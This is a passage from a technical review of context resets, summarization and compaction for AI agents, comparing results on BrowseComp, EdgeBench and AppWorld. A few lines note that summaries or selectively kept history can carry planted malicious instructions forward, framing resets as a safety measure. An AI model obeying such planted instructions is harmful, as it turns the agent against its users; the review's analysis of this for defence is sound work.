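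Suppose that short attempts reach an answer 70% of the time on half of the questions and never on the other half. The average rate is still 35%, but four attempts now reach an answer only 50% of the time. With a precision of 0.62, they succeed 31% of the time, below the long run's 41%. In Su and colleagues' formula, the failure probabilities of successive attempts are 0.65, 0.84, 0.94 and 0.98, because each failure makes it more likely that the question is one the agent can't answer.

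Real tasks are often like this. Shen and colleagues ran an agent eight times on each of 150 programming tasks. It solved 77 every time and never solved 28, so retrying could make much difference on only the remaining 45. *Why Retrying Fails* (Yang, 2026) reports that another coding agent, USEagent, solved 33.2% of its tasks on the first attempt. If attempts were independent, at least one of five fresh attempts would have succeeded on 86.7% of the tasks, but the actual figure was 49.5%.

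Yang's main argument is that retries fail because the agent can still see its earlier failure. In his model, an attempt of *T* steps succeeds with probability (1 − *ε*)<sup>*T*</sup>, where *ε* is the error rate per step. If a failed attempt stays in the context, the next one has a higher *ε*. He applies the model to a coding agent that solved 76.1% of tasks on its first attempt and 81.2% within three. If the attempts were independent, it would have solved 98.6% within three. The model matches the observed results if each retry succeeds only 11.3% of the time.

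This is weak evidence that the old context caused the damage. Yang chose the 11.3% to match the only result the model had to explain, so a close fit was guaranteed. USEagent's fresh attempts also fell far short of the prediction. Yang attributes that gap to some tasks being harder than others, which could explain the first gap too. His proof that clearing the context always beats retrying with the failure still visible follows directly from the assumption that the visible failure raises the error rate, which may be false when the old context contains useful information.

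Clearing the context can make an agent repeat a mistake. Gumaan (2026), in *Feedback That Backfires*, ran 24 simulated tool-use tasks with a 0.5-billion-parameter model that always chose the most likely next token. When the harness deleted each failed tool call before the next attempt, the share of failed calls that exactly repeated an earlier failure rose from 31% to 80%, and success did not improve. Deleting the call restored the context that had produced it, and without randomness the model made the same choice again. Gumaan notes that random sampling would supply some variation, so the result is a poor guide to how most larger agents would behave.

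Replacing the exact call with a short description of the failure lowered the share of repeats to 16%, but this didn't improve success either. A handoff note may therefore prevent more repeats if it describes what went wrong without copying the failed attempt.

### Mistakes in files and lost evidence

In an example from *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026), a model misreads a requirement and starts building on the misreading. The user corrects the model a few turns later, but the plan and the half-finished code still reflect the mistake. A context reset leaves that code in place, and a fresh agent without the conversation might not see the correction.

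Jain and Vedam therefore treat a full restart and a reset that keeps the edits as different actions, each with its own chance of success. They tested the reset on four tasks where Luna had got stuck producing invalid tool calls. After three invalid calls in a row, the harness cleared the conversation but kept the edited files, and gave the fresh agent the original task and a summary of the changes. None of the 20 runs with the reset succeeded, compared with 1 of 20 without it, and the average cost rose by 56.7%. The tasks were almost impossible for Luna either way, so the experiment mostly shows that clearing the conversation wasn't enough to make it succeed.

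In *Fail-Fast, Restart-Smart*, Wang, Lyu and colleagues (2026) used a monitor to stop coding runs that seemed likely to fail, then had a fresh agent try again with a new budget. The agent solved 66.6% of the tasks without restarts and 66.8% when stopped runs started again from a clean copy of the code, so the extra budget alone hardly helped. The success rate rose to 71.8% when the fresh agent could also inspect the old edits, without inheriting the reasoning behind them, and choose whether to apply them.

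How far back a reset goes also matters. *Thinking Traps in Long Chain-of-Thought* (2026) studied models that commit to a wrong idea partway through their reasoning. The models recovered more often when the experimenters cut the reasoning back to the wrong idea and let them continue from there than when the cut came later and left the mistake in. The equivalent for an agent would be to restore both its context and its files to a point before the mistake, which the harness would have to identify.

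Resets also do worse when a task needs evidence from several attempts. Suppose a question depends on two facts, and each attempt finds each of them with probability 0.5, independently. An attempt finds both 25% of the time. If the agent forgets everything between attempts, there is a 68% chance that at least one of four attempts finds both. If it keeps a note of each fact it finds, the chance that it has both after four attempts is 88%. Su and colleagues identify the inability to combine evidence from different parts of a run as the clear weakness of discard-all. A long run that keeps everything can combine it, as long as context rot doesn't make the agent overlook what it found.

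### Comparing resets with parallel runs

If a reset is only a retry, the attempts can run in parallel. In the illustrative case above, four agents working at the same time, each with an empty context and a quarter of the total budget, would have the same 0.82 chance that at least one reaches an answer, and they would finish sooner. According to *Faster Motion Planning via Restarts* (2025), Luby and Ertel extended restart theory to parallel processors and showed that a fixed restart interval is still optimal under certain assumptions.

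A resetting agent should therefore be compared with a set of independent parallel runs that have the same context limit per attempt and the same total token budget. Both should also use the same rule for choosing an answer. Parallel runs can produce several answers and take a vote, whereas an agent that resets usually stops at its first answer, so a benefit of voting could otherwise be mistaken for a disadvantage of resetting.

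If the resetting agent does better than the parallel runs, it must be carrying something useful across the resets, such as its most recent turns, its notes or its files. If it does no better, the gain comes from having several attempts, and a developer could get the same gain without resets. Such a gain is also weak evidence that resets help on long projects. An agent that spends days building software can't fit a complete attempt into each context window, so every reset is a handoff in the middle of the work. Whether it helps depends on how much the fresh context improves reliability and how much information the handoff loses.

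## Web-search benchmarks that compare resetting with continuing

A reset should do little harm in web search. A search agent reads pages but usually changes nothing in its environment, so after a reset it loses only what it has read and concluded, and it can start again from the original question at any point. Most controlled comparisons between resetting and continuing use web-search tasks, and these comparisons are the strongest evidence that a fresh context can raise an agent's success rate.

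### BrowseComp and the spread of discard-all

The best-known benchmark of this kind is BrowseComp, which OpenAI released in April 2025. Its questions have short answers that are hard to find but easy to check. A question typically gives several indirect clues, and an agent may have to propose and reject candidates for dozens or hundreds of steps before finding one that fits every clue.

*Diagnosing and Mitigating Context Rot in Long-horizon Search* (Xia, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent failing on a question in this style. The question asks who was governor in 2005 of a state that shares its state bird with another state, has the lowest population density in its country, and has a border of more than 800 km with a neighbouring state. The agent assumed that the state was American and settled on Alaska. It noticed that Alaska fits only the clue about population density, decided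 that the question might contain errors, and named Alaska's governor anyway. The right answer was the governor of an Indian state. An agent with a fresh context might make the same assumption, but it would not have a long record of searches based on that assumption.

Discard-all became common through the BrowseComp scores of open-weight models. DeepSeek-V3.2 (2025) used it, followed by Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.5. According to the published scores listed in *QuarkMedSearch* (Lin, Liang and colleagues, 2026), DeepSeek-V3.2 solved 51.4% of the questions with its full history and 67.6% with resets, while Kimi K2.5 solved 60.6% with its full history and 74.9% with resets.

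The harness for GLM-5 (2026), another open model, combines discard-all with trimming. It keeps only the five most recent tool results. If the context still exceeds 32,000 tokens, it clears the whole history of tool calls and the agent starts again. GLM-5 solved 55.3% of the questions with its full history, 62.0% with trimming alone and 75.9% with the combination. The 32,000-token threshold was chosen by trying different values, which may slightly inflate the result. The combination also let the agent take more steps, so the gain is not due only to cleaner contexts.

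### The same model with and without resets

Five papers compare discard-all with full retention on BrowseComp while keeping the model and tools the same. Four are by Xia, Lin, Feng and Su, each with colleagues. The fifth, *LoHoSearch* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), tested discard-all mainly to see whether it would help on harder questions. The table includes what survives a reset, which differs between the papers. Scores are percentages of questions solved.

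| Study | Model | What remains | Full history | Discard-all |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feng and colleagues | GPT-OSS-120B | the question | 39.5 | 50.5 |
| Feng and colleagues | DeepSeek-V3.2 | the question | 43.5 | 58.0 |
| Feng and colleagues | Tongyi DeepResearch | the question | 48.0 | 58.0 |
| Zhao and colleagues | DeepSeek-V4-Flash | the question | 58.8 | 67.1 |
| Lin and colleagues | QuarkMedSearch | the question and a minimal task description | 47.0 | 57.6 |
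| Su and colleagues | Gemini 3.5 Flash | the question and the latest turn or turns | 59.8 | 71.3 |
| Xia and colleagues | Qwen3.5-397B | everything except older tool results | 35.0 | 44.6 |
| Xia and colleagues | GLM-4.7 | everything except older tool results | 33.8 | 46.0 |

Discard-all helped in all eight comparisons, by 8 to 15 points. Some of the samples are small. Feng and colleagues used 200 questions, so their gains were 20 to 29 extra correct answers, and Xia and colleagues ran each of 100 questions five times. But chance is unlikely to explain gains of this size across eight models and five set-ups.

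Xia and colleagues tested the mildest version. They describe it as discarding all tool responses except the last, which, read literally, keeps the agent's own reasoning and search queries and so is closer to trimming than to a reset. Performance still improved about as much as it did for agents left with only the question. What an agent keeps after a reset therefore seems to matter little on BrowseComp, although the comparison is rough because the models and harnesses differed.

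A more serious complication is that the resetting agent could sometimes do more work. In Feng and colleagues' experiments, an agent with its full history failed if its 128,000-token window filled up, while a resetting agent could continue for up to 400 turns. On the questions hard enough to trigger a reset, discard-all averaged 268 to 341 turns, depending on the model. Results from the other papers make it less likely that extra work explains the whole gain. Lin and colleagues limited the agent to 128 tool calls per question, including any made after a restart. In Su and colleagues' comparison, discard-all used 23% fewer uncached tokens than full retention on BrowseComp and scored 11.5 points higher.

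Feng and colleagues also tested directly whether long contexts make answers worse. They varied the context length at which the harness reset the agent and kept the limit of 400 turns. On the questions that the agent finished at every setting, accuracy fell as the context was allowed to grow longer, both for GPT-OSS-120B and for Tongyi DeepResearch, an open model trained for web research. Because this comparison uses the same questions at every setting, differences in difficulty can't explain the pattern. The threshold that gave the best overall score differed between models. They reset GPT-OSS-120B at about 26,000 tokens and the other two models at about 51,000, and they justify these choices with results on BrowseComp itself, so the gains in the table may be somewhat optimistic.

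### Smaller gains and losses on other benchmarks

The advantage of resets shrinks or disappears on many other search tasks. In the next table, a positive number means discard-all solved more questions than full retention. Where there are several numbers, they follow the order of the models in the previous table.

| Benchmark | Task | Study | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| BrowseComp-ZH | hard questions about the Chinese web | Feng and colleagues | +3.1, +8.6, +6.8 |
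| BrowseComp-ZH | the same | Lin and colleagues | +9.6 |
| BrowseComp-ZH | the same | Su and colleagues | +3.6 |
| BrowseComp-Plus | hard questions about a fixed set of documents | Xia and colleagues | +4.3, +11.6 |
| xbench-DeepSearch | web search | Xia and colleagues | +3.8, −0.6 |
| XBench-DeepResearch | web research | Su and colleagues | −1.0 |
| Seal-0 | web search | Su and colleagues | +0.3 |
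| Humanity's Last Exam | expert-level exam questions | Feng and colleagues | +1.0, +1.8, +1.0 |
| BrowseComp-V³ | searches that involve images | Su and colleagues | −2.6 |
| MM-BrowseComp | searches that involve images | Su and colleagues | −1.5 |

Many of these differences are too small to mean much. The loss on XBench-DeepResearch is one question in 100, and the gains on Humanity's Last Exam are five to nine questions in 500. That exam mostly tests specialist knowledge and reasoning, so an agent taking it probably collects fewer misleading search results, and clearing them would help less.

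Discard-all also does slightly worse than full retention on searches with images, plausibly because it removes photographs and zoomed-in details that the agent may need to look at again. Su and colleagues tested a method that draws the older history as a series of pictures, including the original images. It scored 31.7% on BrowseComp-V³, compared with 27.3% for full retention and 24.7% for discard-all. When they drew only the text, the score fell to 25.0%. Keeping the images therefore helped, although retaining the full history was a less effective way to do it.

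### Agents that give up early

Xia and colleagues found that agents that keep their whole history rarely fail because they run out of context. They studied four open models with windows of about 200,000 to 256,000 tokens (GLM-4.7, GLM-5, Qwen3.5-397B and MiniMax-M2.5) and allowed each agent up to 100 turns. On BrowseComp, none of the runs ended for lack of turns or context.

The researchers had a judge model sort each run by how it ended: the agent gave up, gave an answer while its reasoning showed unresolved doubts, gave an answer that it believed met every condition in the question, or stopped without answering. The judge's labels matched those of human experts on 98.7% of a sample of 300 runs.

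Xia and colleagues classify a run as an inconclusive search failure if the agent gives up or gives an uncertain, wrong answer. On BrowseComp, these failures made up 58.2% of GLM-4.7's runs, 53.4% of the runs by Qwen3.5 and MiniMax-M2.5, and 44.8% of GLM-5's. Confident wrong answers made up 8% to 12%. They were more common in short runs, but inconclusive failures became the main type of failure as runs got longer, well before the context window was full.

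Hard questions could produce this pattern without context rot, because an agent would search for a long time and then reasonably give up. To check this, the researchers ran each question five times and grouped them by how often the model solved them. Even on questions that a model solved at least four times out of five, its failed runs often ended inconclusively. So agents sometimes stopped searching on questions they were able to answer.

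They also had a judge model mark every step at which the agent seemed to be struggling, meaning it had made repeated failed attempts or no progress. Among runs of similar length, those with more struggling steps ended inconclusively more often, and so did longer runs when the share of struggling steps was similar. The comparison doesn't hold the question constant, so question difficulty may explain some of this pattern, but it fits the idea that a record of failed searches makes an agent more likely to stop.

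Whenever a run ended inconclusively, Xia and colleagues prompted the model to continue, up to twice. On BrowseComp, the rate of inconclusive failures fell only from 58.2% to 57.8% for GLM-4.7 and from 53.4% to 53.0% for Qwen3.5, and on the other two benchmarks it changed by at most 0.2 points. The prompt gave the agent more chances to search but left the discouraging history in its context.

This makes it likely that the history was part of the problem, though the experiment doesn't quite prove it. The harness reset the context at a fixed length, often before the agent would have given up, whereas the prompts to continue came after it had given up. A closer comparison would clear the context when the agent gives up, then allow it as many additional turns as an agent that was only told to continue.

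### What a reset changes

Xia and colleagues then compared seven ways of shortening the context. The table shows results for Qwen3.5 on BrowseComp with the full history and with four of these methods. FoldAgent lets the main agent pass parts of the task to sub-agents, which return only a summary of their findings. All figures except the tool calls are percentages of runs.

| Method | Solved | Gave up, or unsure and wrong | Confident and wrong | No answer | Tool calls |
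|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full history | 35.0 | 53.4 | 11.6 | 0.0 | 21.7 |
| Discard-all | 44.6 | 19.4 | 19.0 | 17.0 | 40.8 |
| Results of the latest three turns only | 43.8 | 33.8 | 18.2 | 4.2 | 40.5 |
| Summary every ten turns | 46.6 | 1.8 | 13.2 | 38.4 | 53.7 |
| FoldAgent | 54.0 | 6.4 | 9.2 | 30.4 | 57.4 |

Discard-all cut inconclusive failures by 34 points, but correct answers rose by fewer than 10 points. Runs that reached the limit without an answer rose by 17 points, and confident wrong answers rose by about 7. A confident wrong answer is worse for the user than an admission of failure. GLM-4.7's confident wrong answers also rose, but by less, from 8.0% to 10.2% of runs, while its success rate rose by 12.2 points.

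The gains also required much more searching. Discard-all raised tool calls from 21.7 to 40.8 for Qwen3.5 and from 27.7 to 46.3 for GLM-4.7. Xia and colleagues therefore describe these methods as a form of test-time scaling, which means using more computation per question to get better answers. On xbench-DeepSearch, GLM-4.7 made 42% more tool calls with discard-all but solved slightly fewer questions.

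Many of the runs without an answer would probably have continued past 100 turns if allowed. The limit puts the resetting agents at a disadvantage, because the agents with a full history never reached it on BrowseComp.

Resetting earlier did not lower the success rate. Qwen3.5 solved 44.6% of the BrowseComp questions when the harness discarded old results at 32,000 tokens (an eighth of the model's context window), 43.4% at 48,000 and 41.8% at 64,000. These differences are within the variation between repeated runs, but all three scores are well above the 35.0% it solved with the full history. The model gave up less often with the reset at 32,000 tokens than at 64,000 (19.4% of runs against 41.2%), but it ran out of turns more often (17.0% against 1.8%).

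Summarizing every ten turns comes closest to the fixed schedule that a reset for safety would need. It did better than keeping the full history on all three benchmarks with both models, by 1.4 to 11.6 points. Xia and colleagues also tried summarizing only when the agent had been struggling for at least half of the last ten turns. Averaged over the benchmarks, this was slightly worse than the fixed schedule for Qwen3.5 (59.3% against 60.7%) and slightly better for GLM-4.7 (60.3% against 58.2%), so waiting for signs of trouble brought no clear benefit in their experiments. However, a summary can pass on false beliefs and planted instructions.

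The best method depends on the model. FoldAgent worked best for Qwen3.5 and also did well with GLM-5, raising GLM-5's BrowseComp score from 44.6% to 60.0%. It raised GLM-4.7's score to 44.0%, but discard-all raised it more. Xia and colleagues suggest that only stronger agents are good at deciding when to delegate.

### Forgetting selectively

In the experiments by Feng and colleagues, discard-all made the agent answer less often but more accurately. They looked at the BrowseComp questions on which all of their methods had to shorten the context. For Tongyi DeepResearch there were 45 of these, and three fixed methods each solved exactly nine:

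- With discard-all, the agent answered only 11 questions and got 2 of them wrong.
- With a summary of the history, it answered 35 and got 26 wrong.
- When it kept only the latest five turns, it answered 42 and got 33 wrong.

These methods rank equally on correct answers alone, but discard-all would mislead its user far less often. Discard-all took about 341 turns per question, more than twice as many as keeping the latest turns. With GPT-OSS-120B, keeping the latest turns solved 43 of the 122 difficult questions, and discard-all solved 35. These comparisons don't include an agent that keeps its full history, so they can't show whether forgetting works better than continuing.

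One example shows why no single method is always best. DeepSeek-V3.2 was trying to identify a rapper. By turn 23, its context contained long discussions of three wrong candidates, plus one new clue pointing to the right one. A complete reset sent the agent back to searching broadly. A summary preserved the wrong candidate that had dominated the discussion. Keeping only the latest turns dropped most of the wrong ideas but preserved the clue, and the agent soon found the answer.

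Feng and colleagues built AgentSwing, a harness that tries all three methods whenever the context gets too long. It lets the agent continue for three turns from each shortened context, then asks the model which continuation looks most promising. AgentSwing solved 60.0% to 62.5% of the BrowseComp questions with the three models, compared with 50.5% to 58.0% for discard-all alone.

The improvement came from looking ahead. When the harness picked one of the three methods at random, GPT-OSS-120B solved 51.0% and Tongyi DeepResearch 56.5%, no better overall than with discard-all. Asking the model to choose without first trying the three extra turns was no better either. The best number of turns to look ahead is uncertain. GPT-OSS-120B solved 52.5% with one turn, 60.0% with three and 55.0% with five, but a difference of 5 points is only 10 questions in this sample.

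For safety purposes, AgentSwing is a poor substitute for a reset. The model sees the original context when it chooses between the continuations, so old material can influence its choice. The harness also keeps whatever part of the history looks useful at the time, and a well-written malicious instruction would look useful.

### Resets against parallel runs

Xia and colleagues also compared shortening the context with running several independent agents. On each question, they ran up to eight agents with full histories, or up to four that used one of the methods for shortening the context, and took the most common answer. They plotted accuracy against the total number of tool calls.

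Before counting the answers, they removed every run in which the agent had given up or seemed uncertain. If no confident answer remained, they counted all the runs. This filter doesn't use the correct answer, so a developer could apply it too. With eight full-history runs by Qwen3.5 on BrowseComp, the most common answer was right 52.7% of the time without the filter and 62.3% with it. Averaged across the three benchmarks, the gain was smaller, between 2.6 and 4.9 percentage points depending on the model and the rule for choosing an answer.

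On BrowseComp and BrowseComp-Plus, where inconclusive failures are common, the best method of shortening the context did better than parallel runs with the same number of tool calls, so its benefit there didn't come from extra attempts alone. On xbench-DeepSearch, where such failures are less common, parallel runs matched or exceeded it, so resets there can't be worth much more than extra attempts.

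That finding doesn't transfer directly to discard-all, because the best method varied by model, and in the single-run comparison Qwen3.5 did best with FoldAgent. FoldAgent keeps the results of completed subtasks in a main context, so it can combine evidence in a way that separate runs and complete resets can't. A direct test of discard-all would compare one run with resets against two ordinary runs, which use a similar number of tool calls for Qwen3.5 on BrowseComp (40.8 for the run with resets and 43.4 for the two ordinary runs together).

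The filter also depends on how well an agent can judge its own answers. When Qwen3.5 was confident, it was right 98% of the time on BrowseComp-Plus, 78% on BrowseComp and 69% on xbench-DeepSearch. Agents that are confident for bad reasons, for example because they all found the same unreliable web page, would pass the filter and could win the vote.

### Harder questions

Zhao and colleagues report that top scores on BrowseComp rose from about 30% to more than 90% in roughly ten months. None of the models in the first table is among the strongest of late 2026. An agent that already solves 90% of the questions has little room for the gains of 8 to 15 points in that table. Resets could still reduce the number of tool calls or tokens it uses, but the published comparisons don't test this.

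Zhao and colleagues made a harder benchmark of 544 questions, which a program generated from a network of about 7.6 million linked Wikipedia articles. The program chooses obscure subjects and clues that each fit many candidates, so that only the combination of clues identifies the answer. GPT-5.5, the best of the eleven models tested, solved 34.7%. DeepSeek-V4-Flash made an average of 61 tool calls when it answered correctly, compared with 35 on BrowseComp.

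With discard-all, DeepSeek-V4-Flash's score on this benchmark rose from 10.0% to 12.4%, a gain of 2.4 points compared with 8.3 on BrowseComp. Zhao and colleagues see the smaller gain as a sign that current ways of managing context reach their limits on harder questions. But the relative gain was larger on the harder benchmark, where the agent solved 24% more questions than before, compared with 14% more on BrowseComp. A gain in points is bound to be small when the agent can solve so few of the questions.

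Two features of the experiment may also have reduced the benefit. First, the harness reset the agent late, only after it had used 80% of a window of about 200,000 tokens. GLM-5's developers chose a threshold one-fifth as high. Second, Zhao and colleagues built the benchmark by testing every question on an agent using DeepSeek-V3.2, an earlier model from the same developer, and removing those it solved repeatedly, so a related model tends to fail the remaining questions even after many attempts.

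Zhao and colleagues added a check, before the agent gives its final answer, that the answer satisfies every condition in the question. With this check, discard-all solved 16.8% of the questions on the harder benchmark and 72.9% of those on BrowseComp. On the harder benchmark, the check added 4.4 points, nearly twice as much as the reset did. This fits the theory that fresh attempts help more when an agent can recognize a wrong answer and keep searching.

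In 16 separate runs, each a fresh attempt, DeepSeek-V4-Flash found the right answer at least once on 38.3% of the harder questions, compared with 9.3% in a single run. If every run had an independent 9.3% chance on every question, the figure would have been about 79%, so the runs often failed on the same questions. Choosing the answer in which the model was most confident scored 24.6%, much better than discard-all with the check, but it took 16 complete runs per question.

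### Finding the same things again

The main objection to discard-all as a general method is that an agent that forgets its search history has to rediscover whatever was useful in it. Xia and colleagues' tool-call counts are consistent with this, although the agent must have used some of the extra calls to look for new information.

Su and colleagues measured this more directly. On 100 BrowseComp questions separate from their main sample, they compared an agent that kept only its recent turns with one that also received pictures of the older history. The agent with only recent turns used an average of 99.8 model calls per question and solved 62.9%. With full-size pictures, the agent used 79.3 calls and solved 64.0%. With slightly smaller pictures, it used 56.5 calls and solved 71.0%.

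Access to old findings therefore saved between a fifth and two-fifths of the calls. How much it improved accuracy is less clear, because the researchers ran each question only twice and the result depended on image size. The agent with only recent turns used 1.86 million uncached tokens per question, compared with 0.79 million for discard-all in the main experiment. The two samples contain different questions, and such a large gap suggests that the number of tokens needed to rediscover old findings varies a lot between sets of questions.

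Despite the repeated work, a resetting agent usually solved more BrowseComp questions than one with its full history, so the objection matters more for how to reset than for whether to. Across the four text benchmarks, Su and colleagues' resetting agent solved 73.7% of questions, compared with 73.1% for summarization, 74.2% for keeping old history as pictures, and 69.0% for keeping the full history. Most of the benefit came from dropping the raw history, and what replaced it made little difference to accuracy.

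With discard-all, an agent that kept only its most recent turns did about as well as one that used summarization, which is encouraging for safety. But these searches are a favourable case, because the agent can find anything it has forgotten on the web again, and the question contains all the requirements.

### Whether training removes the benefit

Resets would matter less if developers could train models to work well with long histories. Lin and colleagues provide a limited test of this, because they trained a model for long searches and then tested it with discard-all. They started with Tongyi DeepResearch, a 30-billion-parameter model, and trained it on example searches, first with contexts of up to 32,000 tokens and then up to 128,000. They then had the model practise searching through reinforcement learning, rewarding it for correct answers.

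The stage with longer contexts raised the model's score by 2.2 points on BrowseComp and by 6.0 on its Chinese counterpart. Reinforcement learning added 1.6 and 2.2 points, respectively. It also raised the share of BrowseComp questions the agent finished within its budget from 58.0% to 63.5%, and slightly reduced the number of tool calls needed for a correct answer.

After this training, discard-all still added 10.6 points on BrowseComp and 9.6 on the Chinese benchmark. The BrowseComp gain was more than twice the 4.4 points added by the training programme, so training on long searches did not make resets redundant for this model. The programme focused on medical questions, and a general one might have helped more. Lin and colleagues did not run the original model with discard-all, so it is unclear whether training increased or reduced the benefit of resets.

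## Coding and long-project benchmarks that compare short and long context

A search agent that loses a web page from its context can usually find it again, but an agent that has worked on one project for hours also has information in its context that it can't look up, such as why it chose a design and which fixes it has already tried. Short contexts therefore compare less favourably with long ones on long-project benchmarks than on BrowseComp. But few of these benchmarks test a context reset. Some researchers gave the agent a smaller window, some replaced its history with summaries or a searchable memory, and some also deleted its files. The loss in performance depended heavily on which of these changes they made.

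### A smaller window on twelve-hour tasks

*EdgeBench* (Zhu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026), from ByteDance, is a set of 134 tasks that can each occupy an agent for at least 12 hours, such as rewriting the version-control program git in another programming language, proving theorems or analysing scientific data. The researchers estimate that a task takes a person 57.2 hours on average. An agent can test its own work any number of times, and it can also submit the work to a hidden grader, which returns a score or a diagnosis. The agent's score, from 0 to 100, is the best it has achieved so far.

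Zhu and colleagues ran Claude Opus 4.8 on 42 of the tasks with context windows of 1 million and 200,000 tokens. They used Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, which summarizes the history when the window fills up. The agent with the smaller window therefore had its history summarized earlier and more often, but neither agent was reset. Both agents kept their files and could write notes. The agent with the larger window scored higher at every checkpoint, by 5.8 points after 2 hours and 4.4 points after 12.

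For this model, any harm from reading longer contexts was substantially smaller than the harm from summarizing them earlier. On the full benchmark, Opus 4.8 with the larger window took roughly the last seven of its twelve hours to gain its final 4.4 points.

The gap did not widen over the run, although the agent with the smaller window presumably kept compacting its context. The damage from successive summaries therefore did not accumulate, perhaps because the agent could repair it by rereading its files. Scores also level off as a run goes on, which tends to narrow any gap.

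### Restarts with and without the files

In another experiment, Opus 4.8 worked on 17 tasks either continuously for 12 hours or in six separate two-hour attempts. The harness deleted everything, including the files, between attempts, and only the best result counted. Zhu and colleagues also estimated the restarting agent's score partway through. For example, they estimated its four-hour score by averaging the better result from each of the 15 possible pairs of attempts. After 12 hours, the continuous runs averaged 43.0 and the restarts 36.1.

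This is good evidence that long runs do more than give an agent extra chances to succeed by luck. It doesn't show how much of the 6.9 points came from keeping the context, because the restarting agent also lost its half-finished work and the grader's feedback.

A smaller experiment in the paper's appendix comes much closer to testing a context reset alone. It uses the Ralph loop, in which the harness repeatedly starts a fresh agent in the same workspace. Each agent reads and updates a progress file, and the harness adds the grader's feedback to that file before the next agent starts. No agent ran for more than two hours, the same limit as in the restart experiment. The comparison agent worked in one continuous session, which the harness compacted at about 256,000 tokens. The table compares the results with those of the other two experiments.

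| What the agent with less context had | Model | Tasks | Change in score after 12 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| A 200,000-token window instead of 1 million | Claude Opus 4.8 | 42 | −4.4 |
| Six full restarts instead of one run | Claude Opus 4.8 | 17 | −6.9 |
| Fresh contexts, with its files and a progress file | GPT-5.5 | 14 | +0.8 |
| Fresh contexts, with its files and a progress file | GPT-5.4 | 14 | +1.5 |

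Fresh contexts neither measurably hurt nor clearly helped performance when the agent kept its files and notes. Each model did better with the fresh-context loop on 9 of the 14 tasks, but if the two methods were equally good, chance would produce at least nine wins about a fifth of the time. Individual scores changed a lot in both directions. With the loop, GPT-5.5 rose from 77.0 to 97.3 on writing advertising copy and fell from 72.4 to 52.6 on building a compiler. Some of the GPT-5.4 averages come from only one or two runs because the service was unstable.

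Besides changing the context, the loop kept agents working when they might otherwise have stopped, and it delivered the grader's feedback in a file. Zhu and colleagues also tested a mode that gives the agent an explicit goal to keep pursuing in one session. It raised GPT-5.4's average from 26.1 to 31.8, more than the loop did, and GPT-5.5's from 42.6 to 43.1. Persistence alone could therefore explain the loop's gains. Still, the loop is the closest test in these benchmarks to the resets that a safety schedule would impose on a long project, and agents did not perform measurably worse with it than with compaction.

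### Why lost work costs more than lost context

Zhu and colleagues explain the value of experience with a model in which the solved parts of a task make the other parts easier. If *x* is the share of the attainable score that the agent has reached and *t* is the time it has spent, then

*dx* / *d*(log *t*) = *βx*(1 − *x*)

The constant *β* sets how fast the agent progresses. Progress is slow at first, when the agent has little to build on, and again near the end, when little remains to solve. In this model, a full restart returns *x* to almost zero. A reset that clears only the context leaves *x* unchanged because the work is still in the files, though the fresh agent may progress more slowly until it understands them.

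The equation gives an S-shaped curve that fits the average scores of all five models tested almost perfectly. This is limited evidence for the equation, because three other S-shaped curves, based on different explanations, had typical errors of about 0.40 points, against 0.39 for this one. The researchers accept that they can't choose between the curves from the fit alone. The restart experiment is better evidence that experience builds on itself.

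One of their case studies shows what a handoff note for a long project would have to contain. GPT-5.5 had 12 hours to reproduce the analysis behind the first detection of gravitational waves from the raw detector data. It submitted its work 224 times and raised its best score from 42.8 to 67.0, but only 27 submissions improved that score by at least 0.1 points. The largest jump came when the grader's feedback showed that the most heavily weighted component, the agent's estimate of the black holes' motion, was lowering its total score the most. The agent raised that component's score from 64.2 to 89.0, then stopped changing it and repaired the signal from one of the detectors.

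A fresh agent would find the current solution in the files, but the lessons of the other 197 submissions might exist only in the previous context. If a note recorded the current solution without the failed attempts, the next agent would be more likely to repeat them.

### The effect of a single summary

Min, Wu and colleagues (2026) studied repeated summaries more closely in *Adapting Context Compression for Long-Horizon Agents with Counterfactual Continuations*. Two models, GPT-5.6 Luna and MiniMax-M3, attempted 90 tasks from AppWorld, a benchmark in which agents operate everyday apps. Each model attempted each task three times with the full history and three times with each of several smaller windows. The harness compacted the history whenever a window filled up, so the experiment tests compaction at different window sizes. The apps kept their state throughout.

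Smaller context windows lowered the average success rate and made the agents take more steps. The share of tasks that an agent solved in all three runs fell much faster than the share it solved at least once. Min and colleagues conclude that summaries make agents unreliable before they make tasks unsolvable.

Part of this pattern is arithmetic. If the chance of success on every task fell from 90% to 80%, the share of tasks solved in all three attempts would fall from 73% to 51%, while the share solved at least once would stay above 99%. Any random cause of failure would produce the same pattern. The difference between the two measures still matters in practice, because a developer who needs the agent to succeed every time would notice the fall immediately, while one who can check results and retry would hardly notice it.

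To find out which summaries did the damage, the researchers returned the apps to the state they were in when the harness made each summary. From there, they let the agent continue nine times with the original history and nine times with the summary, without any later summaries. The harm from one summary, *H*, is the success rate with the original history minus the success rate with the summary. They prove that these individual effects account for the whole loss:

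*P*(success with full history) − *P*(success with summaries) = the expected sum of *H* over all the summaries in a run

Luna and MiniMax-M3 were hurt mostly by severe harm from a few summaries, rather than slight harm from every summary. Of 197 summaries in 82 runs, 47 lowered the chance of success, 11 of them by more than 50 percentage points. Some of the smaller drops are probably noise, since one fewer success in nine tries counts as a drop. The agent took more steps on average after 151 of the summaries, but only 12 summaries added more than five steps.

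The outcome of a run was a poor guide to the quality of its summaries. In failed runs, 43 of 67 summaries had no effect on the chance of success, while 27 summaries in successful runs lowered it. A developer who looks only at failed runs would therefore blame many harmless summaries and miss the harmful ones in successful runs.

Rare but severe losses would matter more on longer projects. Eleven in 197 is a risk of about 5.6% per summary, so a project with ten summaries would have a 44% chance of at least one severe loss. This assumes that the risk stays constant and that the agent can't recover, which is probably too pessimistic. The steady gap between Opus 4.8's two windows on EdgeBench suggests that an agent with hours left often recovers.

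Min and colleagues then used the most harmful summaries to improve the instructions for writing them. A model compared the context before and after each summary, looked at how the agent's later behaviour differed, and revised the relevant part of the instructions. With the agent unchanged, success on AppWorld and two other benchmarks came close to success with the full history and was sometimes slightly higher. Much of the original loss therefore came from omissions and errors in the summaries, which better instructions can correct, rather than from the shorter context itself.

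### When almost every summary fails

In *T1*, Yang, Shi and colleagues (2026) report an accident that came close to a discard-all. They were training a 122-billion-parameter Tencent model to work in a command line. In one training run, the harness requested summaries too long for the context budget, and 98.3% of attempts to summarize the full history failed. The harness then kept only a short fragment of the history. Agents repeated completed work, the average number of turns rose from 22 to 30, and more agents ran out of time.

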